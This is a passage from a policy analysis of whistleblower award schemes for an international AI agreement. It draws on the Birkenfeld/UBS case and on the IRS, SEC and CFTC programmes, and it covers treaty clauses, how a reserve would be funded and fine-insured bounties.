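An award can add to an informant's legal danger, most clearly under Britain's National Security Act 2023. Disclosing protected information on behalf of a foreign power, or to benefit one, carries up to life imprisonment if the purpose is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. Accepting a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years, so a British engineer who took money from such a service for disclosing information could commit a second offence. The Act's definition of a foreign power includes governments and their agencies but does not list international organisations, so an award from the treaty body would probably be safer than one from a foreign government.

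Outsiders can sometimes earn an award with much less risk. In fiscal year 2021 the SEC made eight awards, including one of $110 million, based at least partly on a claimant's own analysis, which can draw on public documents. A researcher in Singapore who used construction permits and satellite images to locate a hidden hall of chips would reveal no secrets from inside it, and could avoid travelling to the country that built it. She could not tell what the chips were being used for, but her report might justify an inspection.

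### What a treaty clause would have to say

The draft treaty prohibits "civil or criminal actions" against people who report violations in good faith, but it doesn't say that they may accept money. A prosecutor could charge an engineer who reported a violation with taking payment from abroad, or with photographing a restricted building before making the report, and leave the report itself out of the indictment.

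A complete clause would cover everything from collecting the evidence to keeping the award. It might read: "No party shall punish a person for gathering listed information about a suspected violation, giving it to the treaty body, or receiving an award for it, whatever its laws on secrecy, espionage or bribery provide." The clause could use the same list that determines which information can earn an award, such as site addresses and chip counts. It would not protect an engineer for also selling a missile design.

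Countries also have to write the clause into national law. In Britain, a treaty gives a defendant no new defence until Parliament passes an act. American courts will not enforce many treaties without legislation from Congress. The agreement should therefore require each country to amend its criminal law before the agreement takes effect in that country. This would be one of the easiest duties to verify, because statutes are public.

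If only the accused country's courts could decide whether a report qualifies, they might find that the engineer had acted in bad faith. The treaty body could instead certify that her report fell within the clause, and national courts would have to accept the certificate. The treaty body should issue one only if she asks for it after her arrest, because the certificate reveals that she is the informant.

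A state that had deliberately hidden a data centre would probably not honour any of these provisions. It would already have broken the agreement's main requirement, and it could punish the engineer without mentioning her report, for example by charging her with tax fraud. Mistreating her would be another violation under the draft, but if the treaty body couldn't get inspectors into the data centre, it probably couldn't get them into a prison to check on her.

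The clause would be more useful to her once she had escaped. Other parties could refuse to extradite her, and their banks could hold her award without treating it as the proceeds of crime. The clause would also help people in countries where courts sometimes rule against the government on national security, and people who report private companies that the government wants to catch. An engineer still inside a closed state would be reckless to rely on it.

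### Getting the money to her

The treaty body has to know who a claimant is before paying her, because she may be an inspector or an agent of the government accused of the violation. Yet the draft treaty requires the body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. Claimants' names should therefore stay in a separate payment office that never handles the reports. A claimant could receive a code when she reports and give it to the payment office when she claims the award. The office could then pay her without the analysts who handle her report learning her name.

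A lawyer in another country could deal with the payment office for a whistleblower, much as lawyers do for people who report to the SEC anonymously, and receive the money in a client account. But a whistleblower in a closed country might have no way to check on the lawyer, so the treaty body should keep a list of approved lawyers and tell her directly, through the reporting channel, how much it has paid.

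Sending an award to a whistleblower's home country would often be dangerous and sometimes impossible. China normally lets each person convert only $50,000 of foreign currency a year without extra paperwork. At that rate, converting a $5 million award would take 100 years. A large transfer would also alert the bank, and any bank that reports to the government would expose the whistleblower.

Tax creates the same danger. At a rate of 40%, the treaty body would have to pay about $8.3 million for her to keep $5 million. Worse, she would have to declare the award to the government she had reported. The parties should exempt awards from both tax and declaration. Most countries already exempt the salaries of United Nations staff from tax.

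Sanctions could block an award to an Iranian engineer even after she had left. If her employer was under American sanctions, a bank might refuse to handle a payment connected with it, because most banks that process dollars have to follow American rules. Each party to the agreement would need to issue a standing exemption for awards. Otherwise, the United States could block her payment by doing nothing.

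The safest arrangement for an insider in a closed state is to hold her award abroad until she leaves. The police would find no unexplained money, and she could memorise her code instead of keeping a letter. The treaty body should add interest, because at a discount rate of 5%, a $5 million award paid five years late is worth about $3.9 million to her. The deferred award would not help her escape, so she would still need travel documents, money for the journey and the asylum that the draft treaty promises.

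An informant may never get out of her country, so the treaty body should let her name relatives who would receive the award if she died or went to prison. This could reassure a parent who would accept the risk to herself but not poverty for her children. The body should pay only relatives who live abroad, and only after speaking to them alone, because police could force a family at home to hand the money over. If her parents can't leave, no payment arrangement will prevent the government from threatening them.

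### Would states agree to pay people who inform on them?

Governments may refuse to join an agreement that pays their citizens to report them to foreigners. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that informants are disloyal. A state that accepts inspections knows who the inspectors are and can cover unrelated equipment, but it can't control what an informant reports. Even a state that complies fully would have to worry that its staff were looking for information to sell, and that a rival could use the reporting channel to identify people willing to take money.

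The same award would also put more pressure on some countries than on others. An award of $1 million is five years' pay for the cooling engineer, but 25 years' pay for an engineer who earns $40,000. A poorer country could reasonably complain that the agreement gives its citizens a far greater incentive to inform. Scaling awards to local salaries would address the complaint, but the treaty body would then pay less for equally valuable information, often to people in greater danger.

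The reply is that verification is meant to expose both sides. The United States would accept a higher risk that someone reveals a hidden data centre in Nevada because China accepted the same risk in Sichuan. If neither intends to cheat, each gives up little and learns something valuable about the other. A government that lets its own engineers report violations for money also makes its promise to comply more believable, since it would be foolish to do so while hiding a data centre that hundreds of people knew about.

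Governments are willing to pay informants, but they resist letting their own citizens sell information to anyone else. In 2022 China's Ministry of State Security issued rules that offer rewards of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more to citizens who report threats to national security, including foreign spies. The United States pays for information on foreign weapons programmes.

This reply is convincing only if awards would leave both countries similarly exposed. Americans can already take a story to a newspaper, hire a lawyer and leave the country, so an award might add little to the chance that an American violation is discovered. It could add more in China, if people there trusted the offer. The Chinese government would then see that it was giving up more secrecy than the United States, and might want something in return, such as more inspections of American data centres.

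The parties could also compromise by legalizing reports but leaving awards out of the agreement, so that any government could offer awards from its own budget. No state would then have to fund payments to people who informed on it. But if an engineer took an award from a foreign government, a prosecutor could use the payment as evidence that she had passed on secrets on that government's behalf. The parties would still have to agree that accepting an award was not a crime.

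## Paying accomplices: the IRS programme and the UBS case

Even if accepting an award is legal, a claimant may go to prison for what she did before reporting. The people who know most about a secret violation often helped to commit it. An award scheme loses these witnesses if it excludes everyone who took part, but if it pays all of them, it may reward the person who thought of the violation.

The best-known accomplice to receive an award is Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who helped Americans hide money in Switzerland. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), awarded him $104 million in September 2012, the month after he left prison.

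### How the IRS treats accomplices

Until December 2006 the IRS could pay informants whatever it considered necessary, or nothing. It still has that discretion in smaller cases. The *Internal Revenue Code* now requires it to pay 15–30% of the proceeds if more than $2 million is in dispute. If the taxpayer is an individual, he must also have earned more than $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. Proceeds include criminal fines and civil forfeitures. FinCEN's proposed rules leave out forfeited property, so the IRS law is the better model for an AI agreement under which inspectors might seize chips.

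The IRS may reduce an award if the claimant "planned and initiated" the actions that led to the unpaid tax. If a court convicts the claimant of a crime arising from that role, the IRS must refuse the award. The claimant must have both planned and initiated the actions. An accountant who files false returns on a partner's instructions has probably done neither, and the statute has no separate penalty for merely taking part.

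### Birkenfeld's work for American clients

Birkenfeld, an American, worked in Geneva for UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. In 2000 UBS agreed to report certain American clients' income to the IRS. The Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009) describes how the bank's staff evaded that duty by helping clients move assets into accounts held by sham companies or stand-ins. According to the charges, Swiss bankers made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 to discuss these accounts, and UBS staff used encrypted laptops to avoid detection.

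Birkenfeld admitted that he and others had told clients to buy jewels and art abroad with the hidden money, disguise transfers as loans and destroy records kept in the United States. The Justice Department's *Former UBS Banker Sentenced to 40 Months for Aiding Billionaire American* (2009) adds that he helped Igor Olenicoff, a billionaire property developer from California, conceal $200 million and evade $7.2 million in tax.

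In 2005 Birkenfeld complained to UBS's legal and compliance departments, then resigned. The bank reminded him in writing that revealing client information could be a crime in Switzerland. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2009), who represented him, attached this correspondence to a letter asking the attorney general to reconsider his case. They also wrote that he had hired American lawyers before Congress increased tax awards in December 2006. If so, the larger awards don't explain why he first decided to report, but they may have encouraged him to continue. The prosecutor, Kevin Downing, told the court that Birkenfeld had seemed motivated by the new law.

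### What he withheld from prosecutors

In June 2007 Birkenfeld spent three days with Justice Department lawyers. He explained the scheme, identified managers and handed over internal documents, but did not disclose his own part in it or mention Olenicoff. He wanted immunity from prosecution before he completed his account. The department refused, and the talks ended in August.

He also risked prison in Switzerland if he named clients voluntarily. An American order compelling him to testify would have exempted him under Swiss law. His lawyers wrote that the Justice Department had refused his repeated requests for a subpoena, but Downing told the judge that the department had offered to seek a court order. A Senate subcommittee issued a subpoena on 9 October. Two days later, Birkenfeld testified that Olenicoff was his biggest client and that the account was illegal.

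Prosecutors in California charged Olenicoff three weeks after that testimony. He paid about $53 million in back taxes, interest and penalties and received two years' probation. Downing said Olenicoff would have gone to jail if Birkenfeld had disclosed the information in 2007. The Senate testimony weakens that claim, because Birkenfeld did disclose it that year, though to a different part of the government. However, at Birkenfeld's sentencing, his own lawyer accepted that he had not been "totally forthcoming" with the prosecutors about his clients.

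### Prison, settlement and award

Officers arrested Birkenfeld at Boston's airport in May 2008. He had flown in partly to meet other government agencies. He pleaded guilty on 19 June to conspiring to defraud the United States. Because he had cooperated, prosecutors asked for about 30 months in prison, half the maximum. In August 2009 the judge gave him 40 months and a $30,000 fine.

At the same hearing, Downing said the government would probably not have prosecuted Birkenfeld if he had revealed his own role and his clients. He also doubted that the government would have discovered the fraud without him.

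UBS had already settled in February 2009, when it admitted helping Americans hide accounts, agreed to pay $780 million and handed over some customers' names. That August it agreed to provide information on another 4,450 accounts under a deal between the American and Swiss governments. Birkenfeld entered prison in January 2010 and served about 31 months, with time off for good behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012).

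### Why his conviction did not bar the award

The wording of the IRS law probably explains why Birkenfeld could still claim an award. A conviction bars an award only if it arises from having planned and initiated the scheme. Birkenfeld was guilty of helping to run a scheme that his superiors controlled. He told the judge that UBS had recruited, trained and pressed him to do this business, and the US attorney in Miami similarly said that UBS executives had instructed their bankers to expand it.

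A stricter reading was possible. Downing said Birkenfeld had moved Olenicoff's money from UBS to other banks so that he and a partner could keep helping Olenicoff evade tax. That looks more like Birkenfeld's own plan. But his information was valuable mostly because it exposed UBS, and he had not designed the bank's business.

POGO (2012), an American group that monitors the federal government, reported that the percentage and the amount it applied to were blacked out in the document his lawyers released. If the IRS paid the 15% to 30% that the law provides for, it based his award on between $347 million and $693 million. The full $780 million that UBS paid is above that range, but $200 million of it related to SEC charges. The other $580 million would put his award at about 18%.

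### How much of the money was due to him?

Birkenfeld's lawyers credited him with helping the IRS collect more than $5 billion. His direct contribution was smaller but still large. In its award summary, quoted by GlobalPost (2016), the IRS acknowledged that he had provided information on taxpayers' behaviour that it "had been unable to detect". By August 2009, about 150 taxpayers were under investigation because of his first disclosures.

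He could identify his own clients, but the thousands of other names came from UBS, which supplied them only after months of pressure from the American government. His information made that pressure possible because investigators learned from it which bank to pursue and how the scheme worked.

Most of the $5 billion came from people who confessed. An IRS programme let Americans with hidden accounts avoid prosecution if they declared the accounts and paid a reduced penalty. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* (2009), someone who had hidden $1 million for six years would owe $200,000, plus the unpaid tax, interest and a further 20% of that tax. If the IRS caught him first, the penalty for wilfully failing to report the account could reach 50% of its value for each year, or $3 million. Once the IRS had obtained his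 name from UBS, he could no longer use the programme.

The Justice Department (2009) reported that over 14,700 people had come forward by November 2009. The total had passed 33,000 by October 2012, when Reeves (2012) gave the $5 billion figure in *On Bradley Birkenfeld's $104 Million Whistleblower Award*. Reeves had worked on the IRS's case against UBS and thought Birkenfeld deserved "every penny", but he wrote that it would "stretch credulity" to credit Birkenfeld with all the money, since the government had also pursued other banks. This concession is more persuasive because the article appeared on the website of Birkenfeld's law firm.

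The IRS can't have included the whole $5 billion in its calculation, because the minimum award would then have been $750 million. An AI agreement could use confessions in the same way without paying an informant a share of everything the confessions brought in. If an engineer exposed a company that supplies undeclared chips, the treaty body could give the supplier's other customers 30 days to declare theirs at a reduced penalty, and pay the engineer a modest fixed bonus if many did.

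### What changed in Switzerland

American authorities wanted client records that Swiss law required UBS to keep secret. The Swiss government objected that the United States should request them through the two countries' tax treaty. But Downing explained that UBS could have lost its licence to operate in the United States if it had defied an American court order. In February 2009, the Swiss regulator ordered the bank to release an initial set of names, and the August agreement covered the rest.

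A Swiss court ruled against that agreement in January 2010, and the Swiss parliament had to approve it as a treaty that June. Switzerland had also agreed to consider requests about other banks where the facts resembled those at UBS, and it negotiated a wider agreement to share information in civil tax cases. It began exchanging account information automatically with other countries in 2018.

Switzerland still punishes informants, however. Since 2015, a person who breaks bank secrecy for financial gain has faced up to five years in prison, compared with three for someone who gains nothing. A government that agreed to share information on AI data centres might similarly keep punishing employees who sent the information themselves, and punish them more severely if they took an award.

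### Stricter rules at the SEC and in fraud suits

Birkenfeld's conviction would have barred him from an award under most other American programmes. The SEC can't pay anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. The False Claims Act uses the same "planned and initiated" test as the IRS for reducing a whistleblower's share, but it gives nothing to a person convicted for any role in the violation.

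When the SEC calculates an award, it leaves out any penalty the claimant has to pay, and any penalty on a company that is based substantially on conduct the claimant directed, planned or initiated. Someone who only took part can still receive 10–30%, but the SEC counts culpability against her. The CFTC's rules are similar.

The ship pollution law has no rule on accomplices, so judges decide for themselves whether to reward them. A ban on rewarding anyone who took part would have excluded the Overseas Shipholding fitter, who built an illegal pipe but also kept a record of the discharges.

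### A director, an engineer and a technician

Suppose a company's research director orders a hidden training run. An engineer sets it up and monitors it, and a technician installs the chips, knowing that the company has not declared them. The authorities later collect a $100 million fine from the company. The table shows what each person could receive as the only informant if an implementing law copied one of the three American models. The False Claims Act figures are for a case in which the government joins the suit.

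| Informant | IRS model | SEC model | False Claims Act model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, not convicted | Up to $30 million, no minimum | Nothing | Up to $25 million, no minimum |
| Director, convicted of ordering the run | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Engineer, not convicted | $15–30 million | $10–30 million | $15–25 million |
| Engineer, convicted of helping | $15–30 million | Nothing | Nothing |
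| Technician, not convicted | $15–30 million | $10–30 million | $15–25 million |
| Technician, convicted of helping | $15–30 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The SEC's rule is the best of the three for the director. He could profit from staging a violation even if the award were smaller than the fine, because the company pays the fine. He could order the run, report it and collect up to $30 million while the shareholders lost $100 million.

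The IRS model is better for the engineer and the technician. They did not choose to break the agreement, and a conviction does not make their evidence less useful. If a prosecutor could cancel their awards by charging them, they would have to trust the prosecutor as well as the agency that pays.

Some people will fall between these roles. The engineer might have suggested splitting the run into smaller jobs to hide it from inspectors, even though the director decided to go ahead. An AI law could handle this by basing her award on the fine minus the part imposed for the concealment. If that part was $20 million of the $100 million, she would receive a percentage of the other $80 million, or at most $24 million.

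### Why an award may fail without immunity

An award gives an accomplice a reason to talk, but the evidence she provides may send her to prison. None of these award laws protects her from that. The IRS could pay Birkenfeld but could not promise that the Justice Department would not prosecute him. The Senate investigators could issue a subpoena, but according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the investigators could offer neither immunity nor help with his award.

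Suppose the engineer has a 5% chance of going to prison if she stays silent and a 50% chance if she reports. Suppose also that she would want $20 million to accept a prison sentence. Reporting then adds an expected cost of $9 million, before counting her lost career. If she has a 60% chance of receiving an award under the IRS model, the award must be at least $15 million to cover the extra risk. Under the SEC model, a conviction would cancel the award, which cuts her chance of payment to 30% and doubles the minimum award to $30 million.

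With immunity, she would need no award to cover that risk. Reporting would remove the 5% chance of prison she already faced, a benefit worth $1 million to her. Immunity costs the authorities no money, but they give up the chance to punish her.

Birkenfeld's sentence may have discouraged others from reporting. *Prosecution of UBS informant seen backfiring on US* (Orr, 2009) reproduces a Reuters report in which Jesselyn Radack, who worked for a whistleblower advocacy group, said at least three potential informants had decided that month not to come forward because of the sentence. Nobody appears to have checked her claim. After the award three years later, Birkenfeld's lawyers said the IRS had sent "104 million messages" to whistleblowers. Accomplices who knew about both the sentence and the award would have learned that reporting might make them rich, but that they might go to prison first.

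Prosecutors have good reasons not to promise immunity too early. An informant who has already been promised it could protect a friend or hide her own worst acts, and a jury may distrust a witness who has disclosed only part of what she knows. Downing complained of people who put "half the leg in the door" by disclosing only what others had done.

Birkenfeld wanted immunity before he told prosecutors everything, but they wanted to hear it all before deciding whether to grant it. An AI agreement could avoid this impasse by offering conditional immunity. The engineer's lawyer would first describe her evidence without naming her. If the evidence was useful, the authority would promise in writing not to prosecute her as long as she disclosed everything she knew, including her own part in the violation. The promise would lapse if she lied or left out something important.

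Competition authorities in the United States and Europe already offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. A similar rule would give everyone involved in a hidden training run a reason to report before the others did. The run's director could qualify for immunity but not an award, so that he could not profit by ordering a violation and then reporting it.

Immunity from one country may not be enough. Birkenfeld had to worry about both American and Swiss law, and the engineer might have worked on servers in three countries. Even if the treaty protected her report, a prosecutor could charge her for the training run. The treaty should therefore require every party to honour immunity promised by any other party or by the treaty body.

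If the engineer's own government ordered the run, she may have committed no crime at home until she reported it. Her government's promise of immunity would be worth little, because it could punish her in other ways. She would need the other parties to promise not to prosecute her for her work or refuse her asylum because of it. They could make that promise publicly before anyone reported, so she would know she could leave safely without first contacting a foreign prosecutor.

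## Who would fund the awards

Unlike immunity, awards need funding. American award funds get their money from fines on violators, so a fine on one company may pay the person who reported another. This works for an agency that collects many fines every year, but an AI treaty body might collect nothing for ten years and then owe $50 million for a single report.

### How the SEC's fund fills and drains

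The SEC pays all its awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with penalties from people and companies that broke securities law. The SEC reported that the fund began fiscal year 2025 with $361.8 million, paid whistleblowers $170.2 million and ended the year with $318.5 million.

The balance fell by only $43.3 million because the SEC had already subtracted $104.9 million of the year's payments when it calculated earlier balances. The remaining $65.3 million is close to the total that the SEC awarded during the year, and interest of $16.2 million offset part of it.

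The fund received almost no new penalties that year. The SEC can add them only while the balance is below $300 million, and the balance was above that level at the start and end of the year. If awards totaled about $65 million a year, the fund could pay them for nearly five years without another penalty. But an award as large as the SEC's record, $279 million in 2023, would use most of the money at once.

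### How one award emptied the CFTC's fund

The limit for the CFTC's Customer Protection Fund is lower, at $100 million. According to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the CFTC deposits a penalty in the fund only if the balance is below that limit when the money arrives. Otherwise, the penalty goes to the Treasury. A single deposit can take the balance far above the limit.

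In October 2021 the CFTC (2021) announced an award of nearly $200 million to one person. Bloomberg Tax's *CFTC Whistleblower Program at Risk Without Lawmakers’ Help* (2024) reports that the whistleblower provided evidence that banks were manipulating benchmark interest rates, a scandal that cost Deutsche Bank and others billions of dollars. But the CFTC's fund had only about $101 million available. *CFTC Financial Statements Audit* (Castillo, 2021) records a $204 million debt for the award, which left the fund with a $92 million deficit, compared with a $117 million surplus a year earlier.

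OpenOMB's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Customer Protection Fund*, a copy of federal budget records, shows that the CFTC planned to pay out whatever its fund held and pay the rest as new penalties came in. Full payment therefore depended on other people's violations. Officials first budgeted for $200 million of deposits in fiscal year 2022, then raised the figure to $1.09 billion. A fund filled this way can swing from a deficit to a large surplus within months. Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* reports that the CFTC's fund held $212.7 million on 30 September 2025.

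The shortage also threatened the staff who handle reports, because the same fund pays their salaries and the CFTC must pay awards first. National Law Review's *Congress Extends Emergency Funding Fix for CFTC Whistleblower Program* reports that in 2021 officials told Congress they had begun to delay cases and might have to send staff home without pay. That July, before the CFTC announced the award, Congress let the agency move up to $10 million into a separate account for the whistleblower office and a customer education programme.

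Congress made that account temporary and has had to extend it several times. The CFTC Office of Inspector General wrote that it expired on 30 September 2025. However, TAF's *Bipartisan CFTC Whistleblower Protection Act Introduced* (2026) says it was due to expire in September 2026, which suggests Congress had revived it.

The U.S. Senate's *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026*, a bill introduced on 29 July 2026, would make the separate account for staff funding permanent. New deposits would go to that account first, even if the CFTC owed awards, until the account held more than $10 million. The bill would also let the main fund keep accepting penalties until it reached $300 million. Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the bill's sponsors, had proposed both changes in 2023.

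A higher limit would make another deficit less likely, but deposits would still depend on the fund's balance rather than on what it might soon owe. The inspector general suggested basing deposits on pending cases instead. An AI treaty body should do the same, but it shouldn't rely on averages. A $50 million claim with a 60% chance of success has an expected cost of $30 million, but the treaty body will owe either $50 million or nothing, so it needs to set aside the full $50 million.

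The CFTC is not allowed to consider the fund's balance when it decides how much to award. An AI agreement should copy this rule, or an engineer could receive less because someone else claimed first. The rule makes a shortage more likely, but the governments would have to deal with it, and they are able to fix it.

Rewarding people for help with another country's case can also cause resentment. Orrick (2021) quotes Dawn Stump, a CFTC commissioner who objected to using the "limited" fund to reward help with a foreign regulator's action over harm outside the United States. If one party to an AI agreement paid for every useful report, its legislators would probably object for the same reason. A common fund would spread the cost among all the countries that benefit.

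### The fund in the chip-smuggling bill

The U.S. Senate's chip-smuggling bill would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund with no limit on its balance during the year. If a whistleblower's information started a case or made it possible, the Commerce Department would deposit the full fine it collected into the fund, except for any money that American law reserves for victims of crime or terrorism.

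A $40 million fine could lead to an award of at most $12 million, leaving at least $28 million in the fund. Each fine would therefore normally cover its own award. The rest could pay for investigating tips, running the reporting website and training staff to protect informants' names. Once Commerce had paid all outstanding awards, it could also spend the remaining money on enforcing export controls more generally.

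At the end of each fiscal year, the Treasury would take any surplus except the amount that Commerce estimated it needed for "outstanding awards". The bill doesn't define that phrase. If it covers only awards that Commerce has already granted, a fine collected in September could go to the Treasury before Commerce decided the informant's claim. Commerce would then have to pay any award from fines in later cases.

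The bill provides no start-up money. Until Commerce collected the first fine, it would pay the programme's expenses from the existing budget of BIS, its export-control bureau. BIS could spend several years reviewing tips with money intended for other work. However, it would need to cover only the running costs, because Commerce would not owe an award until it had collected a fine.

The department can also spend money left over after awards on enforcement, which gives it a reason to keep awards low, especially since the bill says only that it "may pay" them. A treaty body should keep award money separate from its inspectors' budget. It also should not copy the yearly transfer to the Treasury, because without that transfer, fines from companies could build up a reserve to pay for reports of violations by governments, which bring in no fines.

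### Where a treaty could find the money

The parties could combine several sources to fund the awards, such as assessed contributions and deposits. Assessed contributions are dues that an international organisation charges its members on an agreed scale. Each party would pay a deposit when it joins and lose it if it breaks the agreement.

| Source | Who could block payment | Would money exist before the first violation? | Would the violator help to pay? |
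|---|---|---|---|
| Fines under implementing laws | The prosecuting government or its courts | No | Yes, if it is a company that can pay |
| Assessed contributions | Parties that refuse to approve the budget or pay their dues | Yes, if they pay in advance | Only its normal share |
| Forfeited deposits | The country holding the money, or parties voting on the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Sale of seized chips | The state where the chips are | No | Yes, if it gives them up |
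| Voluntary contributions by states | Each donor | Only if donors pay in advance | Only if it is a donor |
| Private donors | Each donor, or a government that bans the payment | Only if donors pay in advance | Usually not |

Deposits would be the hardest source to negotiate, although they look best in the table. A government would have to put money beyond its own control, and it would worry that rivals might invent a violation to take it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, then argued for years over whether they could lawfully spend the money. To avoid a similar dispute, the parties to an AI agreement would need to decide in advance who holds the deposits and what finding releases them, and to agree that no national court can reverse the payment. The accused party should have no vote on the finding.

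Selling seized chips is a poor way to fund a prompt award. If the thousand chips in the cooling engineer's hall lost a third of their value each year, they would fall from $31 million to about $14 million during a two-year dispute. Selling them also puts computing power back on the market. The treaty body could limit sales to monitored data centres, but with fewer buyers it would get a lower price.

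Voluntary contributions could be as selective as rewards that a rival government pays directly. The treaty body should refuse money reserved for reports about particular countries, even though it would probably receive less as a result.

A private donor has helped finance a similar reserve. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The money was for a stock of reactor fuel that countries could buy if their normal supply failed. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million, which they promised within about three years. The stock did not open until 2019, mainly because the agency also had to agree on rules, find a host country and build a store.

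An AI award fund could use the same kind of matching offer, but private money would be more controversial when it pays informants. A donor with shares in one AI company might want the treaty body to investigate that company's competitors. The treaty body should therefore name its donors publicly and give them no say in which reports it pursues.

### What a $150 million reserve would cost

A reserve for three awards of $50 million would come to $150 million. Each award would be slightly less than the $54 million the AI researcher would need if she had a 20% chance of being paid after five years, but her chance would be better with the money already in the reserve.

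This is a large sum for an international inspectorate. In the mid-2020s the IAEA's regular budget was somewhat over €400 million a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban, had a budget of somewhat over €80 million. The reserve would equal nearly a third of the IAEA's budget and about one and a half times the OPCW's.

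The $150 million reserve would be small compared with what governments and companies spend on AI. If the parties built it over five years, they would together pay $30 million a year, slightly less than the price of a thousand H100s. Once the reserve was full, interest at 4% would bring in $6 million a year. The CFTC budgeted $4 million to run its whistleblower programme in fiscal year 2022, so the interest could pay for a similar office without drawing on the award money.

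Suppose a party that provides 20% of the award reserve hides a data centre, and an engineer receives $50 million for exposing it. The party has paid $10 million towards the award, and the other parties have paid $40 million for a violation they didn't commit. The $10 million would hardly deter a government willing to build a secret data centre. But the party can't take its money back, because it paid before anyone reported the violation.

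If the treaty body instead asked for contributions after each award, the accused party would refuse to pay. The other parties would have to cover its share, so a country that normally paid 10% would owe $6.25 million rather than $5 million. Some of these countries might refuse too. The United States, the largest contributor to the UN's budget, has repeatedly paid its dues late or withheld part of them, even without facing an accusation as serious as secretly breaking an AI agreement.

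The parties could reduce the initial cost by paying $50 million in cash and promising the other $100 million when needed. The cash would guarantee one award. The second would depend on governments keeping their promises just after one of them had broken the agreement, so an engineer who came forward later would have a weaker offer.

Paying the full $150 million in advance is the safer choice. The treaty should also require the violator to refund the other parties' $40 million, and could suspend the violator's vote until it does. If the violator never paid, the engineer would still have her award, but the other parties would have to refill the reserve.

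### Fine-insured bounties

A fine-insured bounty would replace the fund with insurance. The violator's fine goes to the person who reported the violation, and every potential violator must buy insurance that guarantees the payment. The American economist Robin Hanson has proposed this for crime in general. *Making It Global*, published on the advocacy website Extinction Bounties, applies it to dangerous AI development.

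A law could set a $100 million fine for a prohibited training run and require a company to show, before it operates a large data centre, that an insurer will pay the fine if the company breaks the law. If the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay, its expected cost is $1 million a year, and it might charge $1.5 million. If the company lets the insurer check its chip logs, the estimated chance might fall to 0.5% and the price to $750,000.

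If an engineer reports a prohibited run and a court or the treaty body confirms it, the insurer pays her the $100 million. Depending on the contract, the insurer may recover the money from the company, raise the company's future premiums or cancel its cover. A company that can't find another insurer has to close its data centre.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the money exists before the first violation, so the engineer gets it even if the company is bankrupt. Another is that honest companies pay for some of the monitoring through their premiums, and insurers have a reason to do it well. Extinction Bounties predicts that international insurers would spread common safety standards in this way.

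Giving the whole fine to the informant removes the protection against staged violations. If the insurer had no right to recover the fine from the company, a company could pay $1.5 million in premiums and have a friend collect $100 million. The insurer must therefore be able to claim the money back, and the informant should receive only part of the fine.

Recovery also matters for deterrence, since a company that never has to repay its insurer has little to fear from the fine. For this reason, many legal systems refuse to enforce insurance against penalties for deliberate wrongdoing. A guarantee like the customs bonds that American importers already buy would fit better. Under these bonds, a guarantor pays duties that the importer fails to pay and then pursues the importer for the money.

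### Would insurers offer the cover?

Insurers might accept the risk because the fine limits their loss to a known amount. Each American nuclear power plant must carry about $500 million of private liability insurance, and insurers share that risk through a pool. However, nuclear insurance mainly covers accidents. An AI company would be insuring against its own choice to break the law, and it would know far better than the insurer whether it planned to.

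The market would also be small. If ten developers each paid $1.5 million a year, their premiums would take almost seven years to cover one $100 million fine. Insurers have no record of past violations to use in setting a price, so they might demand collateral close to the full fine. Large companies could provide it, but a small laboratory might have to close even if it did not intend to break the law. The parties could exempt laboratories whose chips could not complete a prohibited run within, for example, a year.

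A government that runs its own project could choose not to buy insurance. If it bought cover from an insurer it owned, it could order that insurer not to pay. A foreign insurer would need access to secret sites to judge the risk, and the government would refuse it. The closest equivalent for a state is a deposit held abroad, which raises the same difficulties over who controls it.

Extinction Bounties suggests that a coalition such as the United States, the European Union, Japan and a few others could begin without a global treaty. It also argues that the United States could act alone by fining foreigners who do business with Americans, wherever the violation took place. It argues that this would be very unlikely to cause armed conflict, because only a few thousand leading researchers would be affected. That argument is weak for state projects, because fining a researcher for work her government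 ordered attacks the government's policy, however few researchers there are.

The guarantee could still apply to contractors that also work abroad. A party that required the cooling engineer's employer to declare the AI halls it served could require insurance for those declarations too. The insurer could then pay the engineer even though her government had no cover.

### Abusive claims

A $100 million award would attract people who look for violations professionally. Some would do useful work with satellite images and shipping records. Others might forge training logs, break into computers, or bring weak claims in the hope that a company would settle. If each claim cost $2 million to defend against, 20 false claims would cost a company $40 million even if all of them failed.

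Requiring claimants to pay the company's costs if they lose would discourage baseless claims, but it would also deter an engineer who earns $200,000 a year from reporting a violation. A better rule would make claimants pay only if they had lied or been reckless. The treaty body could also screen reports before the company had to answer them.

Insurers would help to expose forged evidence because paying a claim costs them money, but they would fight honest claims for the same reason. An engineer who reported a violation might face lawyers who could delay her payment for years and question every detail of her work. The insurer should have to pay within a fixed time, such as 30 days after the treaty body or a court confirms the violation, and settle any dispute with the company afterwards.

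A company might also try to buy an insider's silence. It could offer her $60 million, which is less than the fine, and she would avoid the risk of a failed claim. But it would have to make a similar offer to everyone who knew, so silencing ten insiders would cost about $600 million. Bribery could still be worthwhile if only one person had convincing evidence. The law should make such agreements unenforceable and let the insider report anyway.

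An AI agreement could use the guarantee without giving the whole fine to the informant. On a $100 million fine, the insurer could pay $30 million to the informant and $70 million into the treaty's reserve, then recover the full $100 million from the company. The $70 million would fill almost half of a $150 million reserve, which could then be used to pay people who report governments.

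## How claims are decided, delayed and denied

Even if the reserve is full, an engineer is paid only after somebody decides that she has earned an award. American agencies often take years to make that decision, and the SEC refuses most claimants. In fiscal year 2025 it made awards to 48 people and refused 275.

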